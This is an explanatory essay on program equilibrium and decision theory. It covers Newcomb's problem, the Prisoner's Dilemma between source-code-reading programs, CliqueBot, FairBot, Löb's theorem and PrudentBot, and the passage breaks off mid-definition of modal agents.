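# Program equilibrium tournaments as a way to make decision theories precise

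## Decision theories and the idea of a tournament between programs

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the source code of the other programs and then chooses an action for its author. Game theorists and computer scientists study such games because players who can read each other's code can sometimes cooperate where ordinary players can't. Writers on the discussion site LessWrong have also used this setting to imagine a tournament in which each competing theory of rational choice is written as a program. This turns theories that philosophers had stated in words into code that anyone can run or prove things about.

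Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected outcome, counting the act itself as evidence. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the rule of following the policy that looks best before any observation, even after you have observed something. The three agree in most everyday choices. For example, studying for an exam makes a pass more likely and is also good evidence of one. The theories disagree when someone else's behaviour is correlated with yours but not caused by it.

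### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first learning the other's choice. The first number in each cell is your payoff, and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better by a point either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player only has to know their own payoffs to reason this way. But the other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 2 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium,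 a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

The game is played only once, so a player can't punish a defection later. The political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the early 1980s used repeated games, and the winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. A one-shot game has no previous move to copy, so any selfish reason to cooperate has to come from what each player can work out about the other in advance.

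Now suppose the other player is your psychological twin, who thinks as you do, and you both know it. A CDT player still treats the twin's move as fixed. If the twin cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 2*q* + 1, so defecting is worth one point more whatever *q* is. An EDT player treats each move as evidence about what the twin will do. If the twin matches your move with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is above three quarters.

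### Newcomb's problem

The most famous case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would one-box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

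| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT weighs each outcome by its probability given your choice. If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of chooser, the values are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

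So EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff as long as the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

According to CDT, your choice can't change whether the money is already in the opaque box. Let *q* be the probability that it is. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every *q*. The predictor's 99% accuracy can affect *q*, but it doesn't change this difference. A CDT agent who trusts the predictor and expects to two-box should set *q* at 0.01, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing worth $11,000. EDT also gives $11,000 for two-boxing, but the theories disagree about what the same agent would have got by taking one box, which is $990,000 according to EDT and $10,000 according to CDT.

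One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Defenders of CDT reply that this odd problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they can grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, and still insist that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are on the table. This concession matters for tournaments because writing a program is much more like cultivating a disposition than like choosing in front of the boxes.

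Podgorski reports in *Tournament Decision Theory* that most decision theorists now favour two-boxing. One reason is that EDT looks bad in cases with a similar structure. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people both enjoy smoking and develop cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. A simple EDT agent refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, and so gives up $1,000 without making cancer any less likely. A CDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that smokes and one-boxes, and they note that the refined versions of EDT that smoke also two-box.

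### Updateless, timeless and functional decision theory

UDT began with Wei Dai's 2009 LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code, receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. The choice of output affects every program that calls the algorithm or something logically equivalent to it, such as an accurate predictor's model of it.

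One of Dai's examples is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months earlier. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. A CDT or EDT agent who has seen the coin land on heads refuses, since paying now gains it nothing. Before the toss, however, the same agent would have wanted to be someone who pays. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is then worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. A UDT agent pays even after seeing the coin land on heads.

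A policy here is a mapping that gives an output for every input the agent might receive. Dai's first version chose an output only for the input at hand, and a 2010 revision made it explicit that the algorithm chooses the whole mapping. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the revised procedure. Before it receives any input, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping and finds the best one, *f\**. When the input *X* arrives, the algorithm returns *f\**(*X*) without weighing consequences again.

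UDT is closely related to two other theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treats your decision as the cause of both your act and other agents' valid predictions of it, and picks the decision that does best under that model. Functional decision theory (FDT) picks the output of your decision function that would yield the best outcome.

### What the verbal rules leave open

Anyone who applies one of these rules has to ask "what if I did otherwise?", and so has to imagine a world in which the act is different. Some other things in that world must change along with the act and the rest must stay put. Which ones? Yudkowsky and Soares put the whole disagreement into one formula. Each theory recommends the act *a* that maximises

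Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is the value of an outcome, and P(*a* ↪ *o*) is the probability of that outcome in the hypothetical case where the agent does *a*. The theories differ only over the hooked arrow. EDT interprets it as ordinary conditional probability, so everything that the act is evidence for shifts with the act. In CDT the act and its effects change and the rest of the world stays as it is. In FDT the output of the decision function changes, together with everything that depends on that output, and this includes a good predictor's prediction.

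None of these answers is as definite as it sounds. EDT requires you to judge how strongly your choice indicates the predictor's guess, which depends on which group of choosers you belong to. The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire ("orthonormal" on LessWrong) remarked that nobody knows how to formalise that, in the discussion under his introductory post *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer* (2012). He also conceded there that CDT is a class of theories. One CDT agent may treat an opponent as an uncertain piece of the environment and assign probabilities to its moves, while another may treat the opponent as a pure unknown and look for a Nash equilibrium. Both agents satisfy the definition of CDT, but they will sometimes act differently.

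FDT and UDT are the hardest to make precise. A decision function's output is a matter of logic, so supposing that it returned something else is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a satisfying account of how to reason from such a supposition, but they call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. This understates the problem, since their theory depends on such reasoning. Dai's post assigns the task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and lists the handling of logical uncertainty as an open problem. One reader of LaVictoire's primer understandably objected to calling a decision theory an algorithm, since most decision theories don't specify how to do the computation.

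### LaVictoire's contest

A programmer who has to submit working code can't leave the computation unspecified. LaVictoire built a series of posts on this thought, beginning with *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I* (2012). The reader is to imagine entering a tournament for spectacular stakes under these rules:

- Programs meet one-on-one in a series of games, and authors don't know in advance which games. In each game a program picks one of several options. It may randomise.
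- The outputs of the two programs fix the expected payoffs. Nothing else about the programs counts.
- Each program can read the source code of its opponent and of the game itself.
- No program carries memories from one round to the next or rewrites its own code.
- Some opponents are there to test the entries, for example programs that always cooperate, or a version of Newcomb's predictor.
- Exact copies of your program may take part too. You don't collect what the copies win, and your program can't tell whether it is the original.
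- You are trying to win as much as possible per round on average. There are plenty of prizes, so you gain nothing by making an opponent lose.

The second rule partly answers the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, because no game in the contest can reward a program for the way it reasons. The ban on memory rules out Tit for Tat. A program may face copies of itself, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, but a copy's winnings don't count toward the program's score, so it can't cooperate with a copy as an indirect way to increase its own score.

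To fit Newcomb's problem into a tournament, LaVictoire makes the predictor a player whose payoff is highest when its guess matches your program's choice. The predictor reads your program's code and tries to deduce its output. The programmer has to specify what your program holds fixed when it evaluates taking one box, including whether the output it expects from the predictor changes too. CDT, EDT and their rivals need different code for this.

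The philosopher Peter Danielson had already studied agents of this sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent on Danielson's approach is a computer program, which can contain lines that let other programs read and execute it. This creates a new kind of failure, since two programs that each try to find out what the other will do and then do the opposite may loop forever and never make a move. The approach also leaves "playing well" somewhat vague, because a program's score depends on its opponents. With the payoffs above, a program that always defects earns 3 per round against unconditional cooperators, the most any entry can earn there, but only 1 against opponents that predict the defection and defect as well.

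LaVictoire's contest was imaginary, though others have since held real ones. It is unrelated to Podgorski's "tournament decision theory", in which a single agent's options are the contestants and the agent compares them in pairs.

### How a program refers to its own code

Many useful entries have to refer to themselves. A program may need to check whether its opponent is a copy of it, or to work out what the opponent does against it. This is possible even though a program can't quote itself in full, since it would then have to be longer than itself.

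The way around this is quining, a trick that takes its name from the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program stores a template of its own text with a gap in it, then fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template. In the programming language Python a single line is enough:

`s = 's = %r; me = s %% s'; me = s % s`

The text between the quotation marks is the template. In it, `%r` marks the gap and `%%` stands for one ordinary percent sign. The last instruction, `s % s`, puts the quoted template into the gap. The program stores the result, an exact copy of the entire line, as `me`. An author can add more instructions, provided that they also add them to the template, and those instructions can treat `me` like any other text, for instance by comparing it with the opponent's code or passing it to a theorem prover. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that the same thing is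 possible in every general-purpose programming language. The organiser of a tournament could also give each program its own source code as an input, which would save the authors some work but wouldn't let them do anything they couldn't already do.

### What a tournament could settle

How much of the dispute between the theories does this setting capture, and what does it leave out?

Arguably, the answer to the first question is "not much". One commenter on LaVictoire's post objected that programs with access to each other's source code are no longer playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, but some "Prisoners' Meta-Dilemma" that only resembles it. The objection has some force, because a contestant chooses a program and the opponent can respond to that choice, whereas a prisoner chooses a move that the other prisoner never sees. A defender of CDT could submit a program that one-boxes and still two-box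 in person. However, the programs still have to choose their moves somehow, and a CDT entry and a UDT entry that read the same opponent may choose differently. If they do, both camps can inspect the difference in the code.

LaVictoire chose this setting to remove complications, such as an agent's doubts about whether its memories and perceptions match reality. However, the setting makes a large assumption, that agents can read each other's source code. A comment under Dai's post describes two people who each design an AI, knowing that the two AIs will finish with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which neither can read the other's code. The commenter thought it perfectly rational for the two people to defect if they played the game themselves, so they should presumably build AIs that defect too, even if this means adding a special exception to an updateless algorithm. The commenter did not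 know the right solution.

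## Program equilibrium and programs that recognise their own copies

The argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the other player's move staying fixed when you change yours. In a program game, the opponent's program can read yours and respond, so if you switch to a program that defects, the opponent's program may defect too.

### The program game and its equilibria

Take any game with players 1 to *n*, where each player *i* has a finite set of acts and a payoff function *U*ᵢ. In the corresponding program game, each player's program outputs an act or a probability for each act, so a list of programs (*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) fixes an expected payoff for everyone. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave the standard definition of an equilibrium in this setting (Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium*, 2004). The list is a program equilibrium if no player *i* has an alternative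 program *p*ᵢ′ with

*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ᵢ′, …, *p*ₙ) > *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ᵢ, …, *p*ₙ).

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses a program. If player *i* switches programs, the other programs' texts stay the same, but their outputs may change.

The definition makes sense only if every list of programs produces payoffs, which a program that runs forever would prevent. Tennenholtz therefore uses a simple language without loops, in which every program stops, and gives a very low payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program.

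The best-known equilibrium program for the Prisoner's Dilemma has four lines:

```
1  if opponent's code = my code:
2      cooperate
3  else:
4      defect
```

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Line 1 compares the opponent's text with CliqueBot's own, character by character, without running the opponent's program or trying to predict what it will do. CliqueBot can obtain its own text by quining, though Tennenholtz's language has a built-in name for it. If the texts match, line 2 cooperates, which is safe because the opponent has the same four lines and also reaches line 2. Lines 3 and 4 defect against every other program, however friendly. CliqueBot is therefore what Barasz and colleagues call unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

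The table gives the payoffs, yours first, when both authors choose among CliqueBot, DefectBot (which always defects) and CooperateBot (which always cooperates).

| Your program | Against CliqueBot | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **CooperateBot** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If you replace yours with any other program, the opponent's CliqueBot reaches line 4 and defects. Your new program earns 1 by defecting, 0 by cooperating, or 1 − *x* by cooperating with probability *x*. All of these are less than 2, and the same is true for the other player, so the two CliqueBots are in equilibrium.

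### Gödel numbers on foreheads

R. P. McAfee described the kind of program now called CliqueBot in an unpublished 1984 article, using the language of recursion theory. J. V. Howard found it independently and learned of McAfee's article just before his own went to press. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), Howard credits the underlying idea to the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A player's Gödel number is a single number that encodes its program. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014) that Binmore himself still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

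Howard wanted to clarify a 1966 argument by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same conclusion, so each should cooperate. He avoided the disputes about free will and backwards causation that this argument invites by replacing the players with programs. He published a working self-recogniser in BASIC, with eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines of data that quote those instructions, and an END statement. It compares the first half of the opponent's program with the quoted lines, then compares the second half with the same lines.

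He also imagined a tournament with five DefectBots and five CliqueBots, in which each program plays all the others once. A DefectBot earns 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot earns 2 against each of its four copies and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. A lone CliqueBot would only have matched the DefectBots' score, since it would have had no copy to cooperate with.

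Another of Howard's imaginary entries runs on a computer so fast that it always has time to compute a slower program's move. It then makes the same move. A slower program earns 2 against it by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Howard notes that the slower program in effect faces Newcomb's problem, with the fast program as the predictor.

Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, compares three reasons that a player might give for cooperating:

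- "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates." This isn't an algorithm, because it doesn't settle what happens when two players both use it.
- "If I don't cooperate, my opponent will defect." This requires each player to know the other's intentions, which depend in turn on the player's own act.
- "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me." Rubinstein finds nothing illogical here, and CliqueBot shows that a program can carry it out.

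Rubinstein also asks whether a program could always make the best reply to its opponent's move. In some games it can't. Suppose that the best reply to *a* is *a*, and the best reply to *b* is *c*. An opponent can compute your program's output and play *b* whenever your program plays *a*, and *a* whenever it plays *c*, so your program never makes the best reply. This problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to either move. DefectBot therefore always makes the best reply, but two DefectBots earn only 1 each, so a program that replies well to its opponent's move evidently may still give others no reason to cooperate with it.

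### The folk theorem

In an infinitely repeated game, players can sustain a wide range of outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who departs from the plan. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. Tennenholtz proved one for games played only once.

The theorem depends on how badly the other players can punish player *i*. Let *v*ᵢ be the lowest payoff to which they can hold player *i*, given that player *i* makes the best reply to what they do:

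*v*ᵢ = min over the others' mixed strategies of (max over *i*'s acts of *U*ᵢ).

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's possible acts. With two players, *v*ᵢ is also the most that player *i* can guarantee without knowing what the other will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the worst your opponent can do to you is defect, and your best reply is to defect too.

According to the theorem, a list of payoffs comes from some program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it with independent mixed strategies and it gives every player *i* at least *v*ᵢ. To see why such payoffs are possible, suppose that the players have a plan in mind that meets both conditions. They all submit the same text. It contains the plan and, for each player *j*, the strategies with which the others can hold *j* down to *v*ⱼ. It also contains these instructions:

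1. Compare every other player's program with this one.
2. If player *j*'s program is different, play your part in punishing *j*.
3. If they are all the same, play your part in the plan.

Each copy can check which player it belongs to, so one text can give different players different roles. If everyone submits the text, the copies carry out the plan. If player *j* alone submits something else, the other players' programs punish *j*, who then gets at most *v*ⱼ. The plan gives *j* at least that much, so nobody gains by deviating. CliqueBot is the special case where the plan is mutual cooperation and the punishment is defection.

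The converse is easy to prove with two players. A player who was getting less than *v*ᵢ could submit a program that ignores the opponent's code and plays the strategy that guarantees *v*ᵢ, so no equilibrium gives a player less than *v*ᵢ.

The plan doesn't have to be fair. Suppose both authors submit this program for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

```
if opponent's code ≠ my code: defect
else if I am player 1: cooperate with probability 3/4
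else: cooperate
```

Player 1 earns ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 2.25, and player 2 earns ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 0 = 1.5. Player 2 can't gain by switching programs, because any other program would have a different text, trigger defection, and earn at most 1. This would still be true if player 1 cooperated only half the time, since player 2 would then earn exactly 1. If player 1 cooperated less often than that, the programs would no longer be in equilibrium, because player 2 would do better with DefectBot.

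### Later folk theorems

Players who randomise independently can do much worse than players who coordinate. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, discuss a game in which two players each fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If both relinquish, they get nothing. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Taking turns at winning would give them 5 each on average, but they play only once. If each relinquishes independently with probability *r*, each expects 2(1 − *r*)² + 10*r*(1 − *r*). This is at most 3⅛, because they sometimes both fight or both relinquish.

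Kalai and colleagues use a lottery that neither player can rig to give the players an expected payoff of 5. Each player's submission names a lottery and includes a number between 0 and 1 that the player picks at random. The submissions add the two numbers and keep the fractional part. If either player picks uniformly, the result is uniform whatever the other picks. If the result is below one half, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. Otherwise they swap roles. If a player names a different lottery, the other player fights. With this device, two players can reach any payoffs that a joint lottery over their acts can produce, provided that each player gets at least *v*ᵢ. Each player can also still play the original game without any commitment.

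Lance Fortnow (2009) proved another folk theorem, in a model where payoffs shrink with the time a program takes to run. Peters and Szentes (2012) developed a framework for games in which players have private information. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) looked for equilibria that hold even when several players deviate together, which an ordinary program equilibrium may not do.

### One extra space

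If someone copies CliqueBot but types an extra space, the new program still recognises its own copies, but it and the original defect against each other. Howard saw that this would produce a population of nearly identical types, each cooperating only with its own copies, a situation he called "scarcely unknown in the real world". If ten authors write CliqueBots with different spacing and each program plays the others once, each earns 9 points, the same as if all ten were DefectBots.

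Two mismatched CliqueBots aren't in equilibrium, since either author could gain by copying the other's text. But if both authors do this at the same time, they swap texts and their programs defect again. They have to agree on a text beforehand, which they can't do in a program game with no communication.

Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest of the code could vary. He also described a pair of programs that recognise each other but not their own copies, which answers the complaint that two identical programs are really a single player. The economist Mikio Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* generalised Howard's program to one that also recognises similar programs as its kin. Programmers could instead give a program a list of acceptable opponents, but Barasz and colleagues call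 this brittle because the programmers must work out whom to trust before the game starts.

Another weakness is that mutual defection is still an equilibrium alongside cooperation. Against DefectBot, no program can earn more than 1, so two authors who both submit DefectBot have no reason to switch. Program equilibrium also doesn't specify which of its many equilibria the players should aim for.

### Comparing behaviour instead of text

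Comparing what programs do would solve the problem of the extra space, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) therefore replace full programs with decision trees, in which each branch carries a condition on what the players do. A player can then submit "cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates", and the wording makes no difference.

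Nothing in this model runs one program before the other. Instead, van der Hoek and colleagues look for coherent outcomes, in which every player's act agrees with that player's own conditions. The number of coherent outcomes varies:

| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| always | if and only if player 1 does | both cooperate |
| if and only if player 2 does | if and only if player 1 does | both cooperate; both defect |
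| if and only if player 2 does | if and only if player 1 defects | none |

In the second row, each player's cooperation justifies the other's, and the same is true of defection. In the third row, player 2 cooperates only if player 1 defects, but player 1 would copy that cooperation. Kalai and colleagues give a commercial version, in which two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, so no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by letting a commitment depend only on the other player's commitment, never on the resulting act.

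Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that exactly one coherent outcome exists if the conditions aren't circular. This doesn't help much here, because the conditions are circular when both sides say "I'll cooperate if you will". They also prove that deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They don't regard multiple outcomes as a defect, since ordinary games can have several Nash equilibria too. But LaVictoire and colleagues object that a rule with several solutions or none isn't an algorithm, and this objection seems decisive for a tournament. The organiser has to score each entry, and if the programs don't determine a result, an entrant can't tell whether a different program would score higher.

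Simulating the opponent doesn't by itself solve this, because two programs that simulate each other never finish unless they have some way to stop. FairBot instead searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and cooperates if and only if it finds one.

### Equilibria and decision theories

CliqueBot's code doesn't refer to payoffs, so two CliqueBots would still cooperate if the organiser changed the game to make mutual cooperation a disaster for both players. The code also contains no check that the two programs are in equilibrium. A game theorist establishes that by comparing both submissions with every possible replacement. Equilibrium is therefore a property of a set of submissions rather than a rule for choosing, which is what a decision theory is.

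It is easy to confuse the question of which program to submit with the question of what to output if you are the program. Vladimir Slepnev's LessWrong draft *loebian cooperation version 2* includes a short proof that CliqueBot is a best reply to itself, and one commenter asked for a clearer warning that the result concerns only the first question.

CDT and EDT agree that a programmer who is certain of facing CliqueBot should submit CliqueBot, because doing so causes the opponent to cooperate and is also good evidence that it will. The definition of equilibrium doesn't settle what to submit when the programmer is unsure what the opponent will submit, since two CliqueBots and two DefectBots are both equilibria. To enter CDT, EDT or UDT itself in a tournament, a programmer has to write code that computes a move from the payoffs and the opponent's source code, even when the two programs are not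 in equilibrium.

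## Cooperation by proof

FairBot has the same structure as CliqueBot, but it asks about proofs where CliqueBot compares texts:

```
1  if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with me:
2      cooperate
3  else:
4      defect
```

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, with axioms about addition, multiplication and induction, and mechanical rules for deriving further sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a rule. PA can express claims about programs because any text can be encoded as a number, called its Gödel number, so "this program cooperates when it reads that one" can be translated into a sentence of arithmetic. If a program stops with a certain output, there is a PA proof of this that follows the computation step by step.

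FairBot can defect only after ruling out infinitely many possible proofs, which no real computer could do. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore give it an imaginary oracle that correctly answers whether a sentence has a proof. Versions that only look for proofs up to some length don't need the oracle, and Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two of them still cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough.

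CooperateBot ignores its input, so PA proves that it cooperates, and FairBot cooperates too. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if it found a proof that DefectBot cooperates, which is false. If PA proves only true sentences, as almost all mathematicians believe, there is no such proof and FairBot defects. The same assumption makes FairBot unexploitable, because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent does.

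The outcome is harder to predict when FairBot plays another FairBot. Each program cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, and it isn't obvious how such a proof could begin. The two programs cooperate, a result that Levine (2026) calls "deeply surprising" in *Math for AI Safety*. It follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

The notation □S stands for the sentence of arithmetic that means "PA proves S". A proof is a finite text, so it can be encoded as a number, and □S is the claim that some number encodes a PA proof of S. It can therefore appear in PA's proofs like any other claim about numbers.

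If PA proves only true sentences, then □S → S ("if PA proves S, then S") is true for every sentence S. You might expect PA to prove all of these implications. Löb's theorem rules this out:

**If PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.**

So PA proves "if S is provable, then S" only for sentences it proves anyway. The discussion under *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) uses 2 + 2 = 5 as an example. Since 2 + 2 = 5 is false, "2 + 2 = 5 has no proof" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof, and therefore can't prove its own consistency. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it will matter for PrudentBot.

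The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, constructed by a logical counterpart of quining. Let L be the sentence "if PA proves L, then S". Assume that PA proves □S → S.

1. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is a finite computation, so □L has a proof as well.
2. L is the claim that □L implies S. Joining the proofs of L and □L therefore gives a proof of S.
3. By the assumption, if S has a proof then S is true. So if L has a proof, S is true.
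4. This conclusion is L itself. PA can carry out all the reasoning so far, so PA proves L.
5. Since L now has a proof, PA also proves □L. From L and □L it derives S.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Löb's theorem allows a sentence to be proved by showing in PA that a proof of the sentence would make it true. This works for "Both FairBots cooperate" because each FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the other does.

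Take two FairBots with different code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". By inspecting the programs, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. Barasz and colleagues call this a "Löbian circle" and complete it as follows:

1. If A and B are both provable, then both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
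3. Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

So each FairBot finds its proof, and they both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev proved this first, in an unpublished draft. Slepnev's program looked for a proof that the two players make the same move. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that this condition is equivalent to FairBot's.

Two FairBots cooperate because each one cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and the four steps above show that such a proof exists. Mutual defection seems just as consistent, since both programs would correctly defect if neither found a proof. But whether a proof exists is a definite fact of arithmetic, so only one outcome is possible. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's model, by contrast, allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

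FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program called CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. The proof is the Löbian circle with "defects" in place of "cooperates". In both cases, Löb's theorem shows that the two programs take the action that requires a proof.

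Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots can differ in spacing or programming language and still cooperate. They can even search for proofs in different theories, as long as the theories share a suitable core in which Löb's theorem holds. In one of Barasz and colleagues' examples, a FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Submitting the first FairBot to a tournament would be unwise, though, because a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent could exploit it. The FairBot would "prove" that this program cooperates, and the program would defect.

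### PrudentBot

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point. It cooperates if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. The DefectBot check is meant to identify opponents that would cooperate with anyone. CooperateBot fails this check, so PrudentBot defects against it.

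FairBot should pass the check, since it defects against DefectBot, but proving that it defects takes a stronger system than PA. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. "DefectBot cooperates" is false in the same simple way as 2 + 2 = 5, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove that such a falsehood has no proof in PA. PA+1 can, because the consistency of PA is one of its axioms. If PrudentBot ran the DefectBot check in PA, FairBot would fail it, and so would a copy of PrudentBot.

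Once the DefectBot check has succeeded, PrudentBot follows the same rule as FairBot: it cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When PrudentBot plays FairBot, the Löbian circle therefore makes both cooperate. The same argument works for two PrudentBots. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent does.

All of these cooperating pairs are program equilibria. An unexploitable program never cooperates while you defect, so you can never earn 3 against it. If you already earn 2, you can't gain by switching programs. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* adds that FairBot and PrudentBot form a strong equilibrium, in which the two players also can't both do better by switching together.

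### Modal agents

The arguments about FairBot and PrudentBot used only facts about what is provable, not the details of the bots' code. Provability logic studies such facts on their own. Its formulas consist of letters that stand for sentences, the usual connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if"), and the box. According to *A primer on provability logic*, a formula is a theorem of this logic exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the letters with sentences of arithmetic. The logic is decidable, which means a computer can always determine whether a formula is a theorem, though no computer can do this for arithmetic as a whole.

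A modal agent is a program whose action is determined by a formula of this kind. In these formulas, *p* means "the opponent cooperates with this agent", *d* means "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot", ⊤ is a sentence that is always true, and ⊥ is one that is always false.

| Agent | Cooperates if and only if | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | ⊤ | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | ⊥ | 0 |
| **FairBot** | □*p* | 0 |
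| **PrudentBot** | □*p* ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬*d*) | 1 |

The second half of PrudentBot's formula is the DefectBot check. The sentence ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, since it doesn't prove a falsehood. PA+1 proves a sentence if and only if PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it, so the formula can express a proof in PA+1 with an ordinary box.

In general, *X* is a modal agent of rank *k* if there are modal agents *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₙ of rank less than *k* and a formula φ such that, for every opponent *Z*, PA proves
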